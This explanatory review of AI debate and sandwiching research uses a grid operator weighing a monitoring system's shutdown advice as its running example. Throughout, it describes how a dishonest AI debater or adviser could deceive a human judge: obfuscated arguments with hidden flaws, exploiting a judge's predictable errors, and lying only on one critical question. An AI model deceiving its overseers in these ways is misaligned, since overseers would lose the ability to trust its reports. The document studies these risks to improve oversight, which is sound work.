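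Honest debaters also make mistakes. If an honest system writes out an argument of 10,000 steps and gets one step in 10,000 wrong on average, there is a 63 per cent chance that the argument contains at least one error. A good critic would find the error and win even if it had no bearing on whether to cut the power, so defeating the argument for a shutdown does not show that the shutdown is unnecessary.

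The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Using two copies of one model ensures this in training, but if the operator did the same, the challenger would have the same blind spots as the system it is meant to check.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even when two debaters are equally strong, the judge can be unable to tell who is right. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong.

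Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime but is extremely hard to factor. An honest debater proves that a standard test is reliable and reports that the test shows the number has factors. A dishonest debater picks some value *X* and argues that the number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it has no prime factors. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number. It can only insist that the argument contains an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

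Barnes and Christiano doubt this trick would fool a judge for long, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments worried them more. A debater can build one by repeatedly choosing a supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true and would help its case if it were. In a version from formal logic, two rounds produce four claims, exactly one of them false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds would produce 1,024 claims.

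A corrupted monitoring system could present the operator with 1,024 such claims about her network. If she had time to check ten of them, she would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one. She could not simply distrust long arguments, because an honest case for the shutdown might also be long and depend on every step being correct.

Honest systems face a related difficulty. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because much of what they know comes from experience. The monitoring system similarly learned to recognise intrusions from patterns in past traffic, so it might be right about the attack but have no argument that she could follow, or only arguments whose errors it could not find itself.

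Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscation by making the debaters write out their arguments in full, where that is possible. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in the form an AI system uses can be far too long to write out in a form that a person can judge. The debaters can then explore only part of it, which allows obfuscation again.

### Prover-estimator debate

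The protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper changes what the second debater has to do. The first debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is, rather than find the false one. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, until a person judges the last one. If the prover named the right direction, it gains more the further off the probability was.

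Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true and rejects the overall conclusion. The prover can gain very little by challenging any one estimate, because it cannot show that 90 per cent is far wrong. If it uses the same tactic in the next round, the error it can exploit falls to about 1 in 100. An obfuscated argument therefore loses, whereas it might have won in ordinary debate.

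The drawback is that some sound arguments lose as well. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, which means that small errors in the parts cannot greatly affect the conclusion. If each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated, so a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, *ρ* is 10. In an example from the paper, a conclusion rests on what the majority of drug studies found, and *ρ* is 4 when two thirds of them found that the drug works.

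This definition dates from a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, also criticizes the earlier version for achieving stability by assuming independent evidence for each claim. The post's author says no specialist had checked the argument, but the concern is reasonable for a power grid, where hundreds of devices may report through the same compromised server.

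The protocol rejects the prover's claim when no stable argument is available. The paper describes this as erring on the side of safety, but rejecting a sound case for a shutdown would not be safe for the operator's region.

The guarantee against false claims also holds only on average over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they do not prove that the judge can tell who is right on every question. The guarantee therefore does not rule out an adviser that lies only about the shutdown. Repeating the debate would not help, because the average is over different questions, not repeated debates on the same question.

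Even in training, the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers may be small. With a *ρ* of 4 and five rounds, a developer would need on the order of a thousand debates to see a useful signal. The computation the estimator needs also grows very quickly with the number of claims per round, and with ten claims the bound includes a factor of about a billion. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers. Guan and Hou's unsuccessful attempt to train this form of debate, described earlier, suggests that finding such an estimator by ordinary training may be hard.

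### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

All of these protocols end with a human judgement, which the theory assumes is correct or, at worst, randomly wrong. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Irving and colleagues discuss one example, belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If both debaters accept a premise that the judge rejects, an honest argument based on that premise may fail without being refuted.

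Researchers suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and finding out which questions people cannot judge. But a majority vote does not help if every engineer in the control room learned the same wrong rule.

Debate can make a predictable mistake more dangerous because the debaters choose the final question. Suppose the operator always reads the times in one log as local time when they are in universal time. The mistake may hardly matter in her daily work, but a dishonest debater that knew about it could steer the dispute towards a question that depends on that log, and her wrong answer would decide the debate.

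Irving distinguishes two conditions for safety. First, the full process of human judgement, without shortcuts, has to reach a safe answer even if some of its parts are slightly wrong. Second, debate has to reproduce such an answer. Systematic bias can break the first condition before the protocol matters, though he thinks a better protocol might compensate for some of the bias.

One proposal lets the second debater overrule the judge on a small share of possible questions. The first debater can then win only with an argument that would hold even if the human judge got that share of questions wrong, whichever questions they were. In the grid case, the challenger could reverse the operator's answers about the log, so the monitoring system would need evidence that didn't rely on the log.

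It is hard to say which questions the share should be measured against. If it is measured against all the questions people ordinarily answer, even one in a million might include every question about tonight's alarm. The challenger could then overrule the operator on everything and always win. If it is measured against only the questions that come up in debates, someone has to show that people are rarely wrong about those, and trained debaters may ask very unusual questions.

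### When both debaters defend bad options

The theorems cover yes-or-no questions, and many experiments give the judge two answers, exactly one of which is correct. But the operator has more than two options. She could disconnect the control network and send crews to run the substations by hand, black out one district, or spend 20 minutes on further checks.

Suppose a regional blackout would do 10 units of expected harm, carrying on as normal would do 50, and running the substations by hand would do 2. A debate between the first two options should end in favour of the blackout. Each debater can attack the other's option truthfully, and the judge can choose correctly between the two, but her choice would still do five times as much expected harm as running the substations by hand. The debate would also have made her more confident in the blackout.

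Irving and colleagues avoid this in principle by letting debaters choose their own answers. In their example, two systems recommend holiday destinations and the judge can compare any two destinations. A system that opens with a poor destination loses to one that names a better one, so under perfect play the best destination wins. The operator should therefore ask what to do in the next two hours, not whether to accept the recommendation. But this helps only if one of the debaters finds the option of running the substations by hand before committing to an answer. Debaters cannot switch answers, so one that finds this option halfway through loses if it says so. The operator could instead hold a second debate in which a new challenger may propose anything against the winner of the first, and repeat this while time allows.

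Sometimes the debaters differ only over how likely an attack is. If one says 98 per cent and the other 99.99 per cent, the outcome would usually favour the second, even if 98 per cent was the honest figure. Barnes and Christiano solve this in training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities over many questions. The operator can learn very little from a single outcome about which figure was better.

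The honest answer may also be that nobody can tell before the deadline. Irving and colleagues say the judge should reward a debater that gives this answer and defends it successfully, because debaters would otherwise learn to claim knowledge they lack. The operator would then know the evidence is inconclusive, but she would still have to decide whether to cut the power.

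## What human studies of debate found

The theorems don't show whether reading a debate between fallible debaters helps a person judge better. To test this, researchers pick questions they already know the answers to, have one debater argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and ask people to judge which is right.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first such experiments. People debated difficult reading-comprehension questions in front of human judges, with one turn per side in one study and two in another. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. The debates may have been too short. The case for debate rests on lies being easy to refute, and a debater with only one turn has little chance to answer the other side.

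### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues placed fewer limits on their debaters. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Each question was about a science fiction story of roughly 28,000 characters, which only the debaters could read. This information gap stands in for the greater knowledge of a future AI system. The judge saw two possible answers, the debaters' arguments, and short quotations marked as genuine. She could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

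Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 25. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed in the meantime. The judges also received feedback after every debate, which the grid operator does not get.

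When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated quotations it had already used. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time. Debate has little to add when the adviser's lies are this easy to spot, so the result is weak evidence of how much debate would help against an adviser that lies well.

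Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of wrong verdicts. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round. In another 8 per cent, the judge had stopped immediately after changing her mind, so neither debater could respond to her new reasoning. In 46 per cent, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38 per cent, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. Some debates had several of these faults. The percentages come from only about 24 debates, so "a quarter" means six. They also don't show how often judges who stopped early were right.

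A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that language models could debate well enough to help people. They used questions from the same collection, but had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Their 21 judges were paid annotators with weeks of practice, chosen from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. The judges received no feedback on their accuracy during the test.

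These judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. When they saw only the question and the two answers, a condition Khan and colleagues call the naive baseline, they were right 60 per cent of the time. Debate therefore improved on the baseline by 28 percentage points and consultancy by 18.

Judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. If the same held for the operator, she could let two systems debate without her and use the time to telephone the substations.

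### When debate helps and when it doesn't

Both of these studies hid the decisive text from the judge, and much of the benefit may depend on that. Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions, with language models as the judges. When the judges could not see a source article, they were usually more accurate with a debate than when answering alone. Debate gave little or no advantage when the judges and debaters saw the same material, as with mathematics and logic problems. Judges that could read the article did better than judges that read a debate about it.

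In these experiments, debate worked partly by helping to find the right passage. That would help the operator, who cannot read weeks of network traffic in two hours. But she may also be unable to interpret the records once she has them, and in that respect her problem is closer to the mathematics questions, where debate helped less.

The judges in the story experiments could also trust the quotations. In further tests with model judges, Khan and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote and was highest when they could only quote. To get the same benefit, the operator would need quotations from a copy of the logs that the intruders could not alter.

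Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. They also removed the rebuttals from debates, leaving the proposed answer and one independent critique, and the model judges did about as well as before. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three turns to one.

This is hard to reconcile with the human judges who went wrong after stopping too early. The explanation may be that models are bad at following long arguments, since the weaker model judges used by Khan and colleagues became less accurate after the second round. Six debates may also be too few to show that stopping early was a mistake. The operator could reasonably get one good critique and then allow the monitoring system a single reply, which would take only minutes.

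Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A grid company could run these tests on old alarms whose causes its engineers now know, but not on emergency shutdowns, because the system has never recommended one.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges almost always began close to 50:50, because nobody has prior opinions about an obscure story. An operator who has dealt with hundreds of faulty sensors would already lean one way. Two more recent studies tested judges who already had beliefs about the subject.

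In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Participants answered before and after each session, and there were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

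Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while with consultancy it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. With consultancy, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent and sceptics' rose from 59 to 64 per cent. Debate ended 15 points ahead of consultancy among mainstream judges but only about five points ahead among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

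Most worryingly, judges who started with the right answer often gave it up when a consultant argued for the wrong one. In 140 such sessions, only 49.3 per cent of judges kept the right answer, and among those with mainstream views only 39.5 per cent did. An operator who correctly suspected a faulty sensor would be in the same position if she could consult only the monitoring system and it told her the sensor was working.

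Debate protected such judges much better. Although one debater always argues against the judge's initial answer, only 12 to 20 per cent of judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been. Debate was less good at correcting firm mistakes. Among judges who were strongly confident in a wrong answer, a third switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 42 per cent after a consultancy, though this difference could also be due to chance.

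The largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), analysed 507 human judgments about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and laboratory-grown embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated from their own knowledge, with no hidden text. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. In one debate, one copy argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that the country had only funded exploratory research.

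Each participant judged a single case, so nobody could learn from one debate how to judge the next. In this respect, they were more like the operator than the judges in the earlier studies were. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among the 92 people in the main debate group and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among the 80 in the consultancy group. In the debate group, 19 people changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from the right answer to a wrong one. In the consultancy group, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to a wrong one.

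The debate group did worse than guessing at the start because about half its members held a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the researchers had written each wrong answer to fit such a belief. Unlike Rahman and colleagues, who recruited sceptics, they did not select people for their false beliefs. Their sample turned out to be roughly balanced, and where it wasn't, they removed responses at random from the larger side. Before the debate, people with the false belief got 20 per cent of the specific questions right, compared with 62 per cent for the others. Afterwards the figures were 44 and 70 per cent, so people who began with the false belief still got most questions wrong after hearing the case against it.

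The gain of 16 points probably overstates debate's effect. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. People who stopped believing a false answer and simply guessed would also have moved up towards 50 per cent. The debate group finished with 53 right answers out of 92, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in 11. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance.

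The rest of the experiment provides better evidence. Two more groups read a debate in the same way before having a discussion. Across all three groups, which totalled 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent. A gain of that size in a sample that large is harder to dismiss, although 59 per cent is low for a question with two possible answers.

Consultancy also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they had become no more accurate. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. The operator might well feel surer after questioning the monitoring system for half an hour, but that would be poor evidence that she was right.

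### Several judges for one debate

Several judges together might be much more accurate than one judge who is only slightly better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 of their participants, after the experiment, into 72 groups of three whose members had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43 per cent of the groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence raised these figures to 46 and 65.3 per cent.

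The second method, weighting the votes, gave the best human result in the study, but the evidence for preferring it is slight. It scored 65.3 per cent against 62.5 per cent, a difference of two groups out of 72. It was already two groups ahead before anyone read a debate, and both methods then gained 14 groups.

Weak individual judges also limit the gain from voting. If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 65 per cent of the time. With eleven such people, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 65 people. The operator might find a dozen colleagues with time to read a debate, which is too few for voting alone to make a weak judgment reliable.

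Her colleagues would probably not err independently either. In the study, groups in which most members held the false general belief were right 42 per cent of the time after the debate, compared with 83 per cent for the other groups. Engineers from one control room may also share a false belief, so she should ask people outside it too, if she can reach any.

In one of the discussion groups, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it. Over the whole session, their average confidence rose from 56 to 71. With two hours to decide, the operator would do better to skip a meeting, collect written votes, and spend the remaining time checking facts.

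AI judges are easier to add than human colleagues, but adding more of them did not reliably improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave panels of models true or false beliefs about the topics and had them discuss the debates. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent during the discussion. In panels of copies that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave way to the majority more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved during discussion, from 58 to 64 per cent. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions about whom to imitate, so the improvement may not have come from the mixture of models. The result is still a reason to prefer different models to more copies of the same one.

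### How often a confident judge is wrong

The operator will act on one verdict, so she needs to know how much to trust it when she feels sure. Three of the studies report how often confident judges were right after a debate.

| Study | Confidence of the judge | Right | Right verdicts for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | at least 75% | 94% | about 16 |
| Michael and colleagues | at least 95% | 88% | about 7 |
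| Carro and colleagues | at least 85% | 75% | 3 |

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges who claimed to be at least 95 per cent sure were wrong about one time in eight, when they should have been wrong at most one time in 20. In the newest study, a quarter of the most confident verdicts were wrong. The annotators trained by Khan and colleagues, by contrast, were right more often than they claimed.

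The annotators' advantage could come from their weeks of practice, the verified quotations, or both. The participants in the newest study had neither. The operator knows her field much better than they knew theirs, but like them she would be judging her first debate, and she might have nothing she could verify. She would therefore be unwise to assume that she is as reliable as the annotators.

A judge's confidence is useful when a supervisor can discard doubtful cases. Khan and colleagues reached 94 per cent accuracy by setting aside every verdict with confidence below 75 per cent, which left 65 per cent of the questions. Judges were right 88 per cent of the time overall, so they must have been right on only about 77 per cent of the questions set aside. A developer labelling training data can discard those questions, but the operator has only one case and has to decide it. If the debate leaves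 her unsure, she has to fall back on how reliable she thinks the monitoring system is and how much harm each mistake would do.

The last column of the table shows roughly how much weight her verdict deserves when she is sure. Every experiment had one right answer and one wrong answer, so these ratios can serve as the likelihood ratios used earlier to update her odds. If she began at 19 to 1 in favour of the recommendation, a confident rejection as reliable as the annotators' would lower her odds to about 1.2 to 1. A rejection as reliable as those in the newest study would lower them to about 6 to 1, so in both cases the recommendation would still be more likely right than wrong.

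A judge's stated confidence can be a worse guide to whether she is right than the average accuracy of all judges. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, counted as one if she was right and zero if she was wrong. Lower scores are better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. But the debate judges were right 70 per cent of the time, and they would have scored 0.21 if they had given the same answers and reported 70 per cent confidence every time.

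The operator could learn how accurate her confidence is by judging practice debates before any emergency. After 50 debates about old alarms, she would know whether, when she feels 95 per cent sure, she is right 95 per cent of the time or 80 per cent, at least for ordinary alarms. Nobody can give her that correction during the two hours she has in an emergency.

### Doing better than simply agreeing

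Debate beat consultancy in most of these comparisons, but a consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. The operator needs to know whether debate would lead to better decisions than agreeing with a monitoring system that is usually right.

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges accepted the consultant's answer in 84 per cent of the sessions where it was right and 63 per cent of those where it was wrong. If they had accepted answers at the same rates from an adviser that was right in 90 of 100 cases, they would have reached the right answer in roughly 79 cases, 11 fewer than if they had always agreed with the adviser.

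Following the debate verdicts would have produced even fewer correct decisions. If the judges were right in 70 per cent of debates, whether the recommendation was right or wrong, they would have caught seven of the ten wrong recommendations but rejected 27 of the 90 right ones, making 70 correct decisions in total. Debate would be worth using only if accepting a wrong recommendation did much more harm than rejecting a right one. In the grid case, rejecting a right one would probably do more harm.

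Judges might become more trusting if they knew that the adviser was usually right, so these figures are only illustrative. There is more direct evidence in the studies themselves. When Khan and colleagues gave a model judge the whole story, it answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while people who read a debate answered 88 per cent correctly. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models before showing them any debate or giving them any false beliefs, and the models got between 85 and 93 per cent of the questions right. People got 58 per cent right after the main debates, and 65 per cent with the best voting method. They would have been right far more often on these questions if they had accepted the answers of any one of the models.

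That comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, because the models were trying to answer correctly. Debate is meant for an adviser that may be trying to deceive, and the consultants who argued for wrong answers imitated one. A consultant who is right half the time would be a fair model of the operator's situation if she thought there was an even chance that intruders controlled the monitoring system, but a very poor one if she thought the chance was one in 50.

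Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing a usually honest adviser when they compared open debate with open consultancy. Open debate caught more of the adviser's wrong choices. But when the source article was hidden from the judge, open consultancy produced more accurate verdicts overall, because the adviser was right often enough that judges did better by agreeing with it. On the other questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

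The judges in that experiment were models. In the human studies by Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues, the consultant always had to argue for an assigned answer, so these studies don't show whether debate helps a person who already has a good adviser. A direct test would give people an adviser that is usually right and occasionally deceptive, and compare their decisions with the results of always accepting its advice. Experiments in which people use an ordinary assistant, and sometimes also see arguments for both answers, come closer to this test.

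## What sandwiching experiments found

In sandwiching experiments, people answer questions with help from a model that knows more than they do. Like the grid operator's monitoring system, the model gives its own answer instead of arguing for an assigned one, so researchers can compare people's decisions with those they would have made by simply accepting the model's advice.

### Cotra's proposal

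The idea of sandwiching comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her main example was health advice. The language model GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about illness, and Cotra thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to continue text the way an internet user might, so it wouldn't necessarily give the best advice it could.

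Cotra proposed that researchers look for ways to help people who know less than a model reach the same judgments as experts, as practice for a time when models outperform every expert. One reader of her essay compared the problem to a business owner asking a lawyer to draft a contract when the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. The reader doubted that anyone had found a good solution in centuries of such dealings. Another reader pointed out that competent people could play the non-experts if researchers gave them too little time. Lack of time is also part of the operator's difficulty.

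Cotra conceded that her proposal did little about models that behave well during testing and betray people later. Most of the experiments since then share this weakness, because their models' mistakes are not deliberate. The results apply more directly if the monitoring system has misread a faulty sensor than if intruders control it.

### People with a chat assistant in 2022

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the proposal, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from practice exams ranging from high-school to professional level. The other was about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes per question. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with a chat assistant and 100 without.

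| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and they beat people working alone by a wider margin. These figures exclude the best participant in each group. Both had done better than the model without help, which violates the assumption that the model is more capable than the participants. Excluding them also made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help.

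The participants developed some sensible habits. They asked for individual facts before asking the whole question, cleared the conversation and asked about each option separately, and requested quotations they could look up in the story. The operator could do all of this within her two hours.

But the assistant also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent. When the researchers combined the participants' votes, confidence reached the maximum of 99 per cent on 84 of the 100 questions, and about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues say their results are not strong enough to justify using the method where the stakes are high.

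Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer a less impressive explanation for the gains. In *Confirmation bias*, they reanalysed the exam data and found that participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger difference. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

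Rough arithmetic shows that people could have reached their assisted score of 75.4 per cent by accepting the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own. They scored 57 per cent alone, which is what they would get if they knew 43 per cent of the exam answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. The model also scored 57 per cent when asked directly. If it was equally accurate on the questions people didn't know, accepting its answers to those would have given them between 75 and 76 per cent overall.

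The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. People probably talk longer about harder questions, so long conversations could precede wrong answers even if talking helped. The pattern also didn't appear on the story questions, where participants could check the model's claims against the text.

Deferring only when in doubt depends on the operator knowing things that the model doesn't. She may know that a crew replaced a sensor this morning and forgot to record it, which would give her a good reason to doubt the system. She has no such advantage when reading weeks of network traffic.

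### An adviser that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which people's own knowledge would help less. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could discuss each question with GPT-3.5 but could not look anything up. They knew the model was usually right but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four.

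Participants typically spent about seven minutes on each question. Talking to the model raised their accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting its initial answers. A shortfall this large would appear by chance less than one time in 100. They fell short even though the researchers had given them the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants recommended.

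Half of the participants began by reading two arguments from the model, one for each answer, as in a single-round debate. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the arguments made people more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong, and the researchers found no matching drop in accuracy when it was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

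Reading both arguments also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Their Brier score was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for people who hadn't read the arguments (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues think this is because the people who hadn't read them trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. The same trust would have hurt their scores if the model had been a poor adviser.

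### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The operator might try to do better by checking the system's claims against outside sources. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 paid freelancers did this for 48 questions each over several weeks. They estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right three times in four.

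Half of the freelancers did their own searches and were right 74 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4. The other half also received a list of points GPT-4 suggested they look into, and they did no better, at 73 per cent. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of these suggestions were likely to guide a non-expert usefully.

After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Automation bias may have contributed, since people who expect a machine to be right start their research already believing its answer.

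A wrong answer can also contain many true statements, and confirming them makes the conclusion seem more trustworthy. The operator could confirm that four sensors gave abnormal readings at the times the system reported, but this would be equally true if the sensors had a faulty power supply. She would learn more by checking a fact that should be different if there were no attack.

Two obvious remedies did not prevent the rise in confidence. All the freelancers recorded their own estimates before they saw GPT-4's answers, and the last group of 39 also earned a $15 bonus for almost every question they got right.

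Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73 per cent of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the main groups. Two scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the model's answer may bring everyone's accuracy closer to the model's, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. The operator has already read the system's recommendation, but an engineer she telephones could look at the records before hearing it.

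### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI system's output help people without misleading them. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, and individual people were right 75.1 per cent of the time.

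The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On 280 sentences, at most 62 per cent of the runs agreed. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5 per cent of these, while a majority vote among people was right on 71.3 per cent. Using people's votes for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off after seeing that it did well on the same sentences.

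They then tried nine kinds of assistance on the sentences the fact-checker was unsure about, with about 70 people in each group. People with no assistance were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 per cent of the time. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 per cent with no assistance to 79.3 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, people with the evidence scored 64.0 per cent and those with no assistance scored 61.5 per cent, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

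Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised people's accuracy to 86 per cent when the fact-checker was right, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate than people with no help. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also misled people. Showing a pair of opposing cases, similar to a short debate, neither helped nor harmed them. With evidence alone and a majority vote on the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

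The operator could use both ideas. She could ask colleagues to judge the records the system relied on without showing them its explanation. She could also have the system repeat its analysis 50 times and give her own judgment more weight if the runs disagreed. Repetition would not protect her if intruders had made the system report the same attack every time.

Jain and colleagues later tested people from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. On the uncertain sentences, seeing evidence alone no longer helped them, and seeing the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. A control-room display designed around tests on beginners could therefore mislead experienced engineers.

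### How rarely people know better

The fact-checking study covered one kind of task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether the gains extend to others. They assembled 1,886 questions on subjects such as advanced science, long texts and detecting deception, and collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. After setting aside questions that were too easy for the model, they compared the two on 952 questions. The model answered 68.9 per cent correctly, and a majority vote of people answered 49.9 per cent correctly.

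People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on only about 78 per cent. The model was right and people wrong on about 28 per cent, so siding with people at every disagreement would have introduced about three errors for each one it corrected. The researchers' best method of choosing between them, based on how confident each was, scored 69.3 per cent. This was 0.4 points better than the model alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

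Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7. But most of the improvement came from adopting the model's correct answers. People gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

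On the three sets of questions about deceptive behaviour, the model's confidence didn't indicate whether its answer was right, so it couldn't show when to ask a human. But people and the model made different mistakes on these questions. In one set, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. The operator might similarly notice that a recommendation came with unusual pressure to act quickly, even if she couldn't follow the technical case for it.

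The participants were not experts, and the study used only one model. Engineers would presumably do better on questions about their own grid. But more capable models than GPT-5-mini are now available, and a better model leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct.

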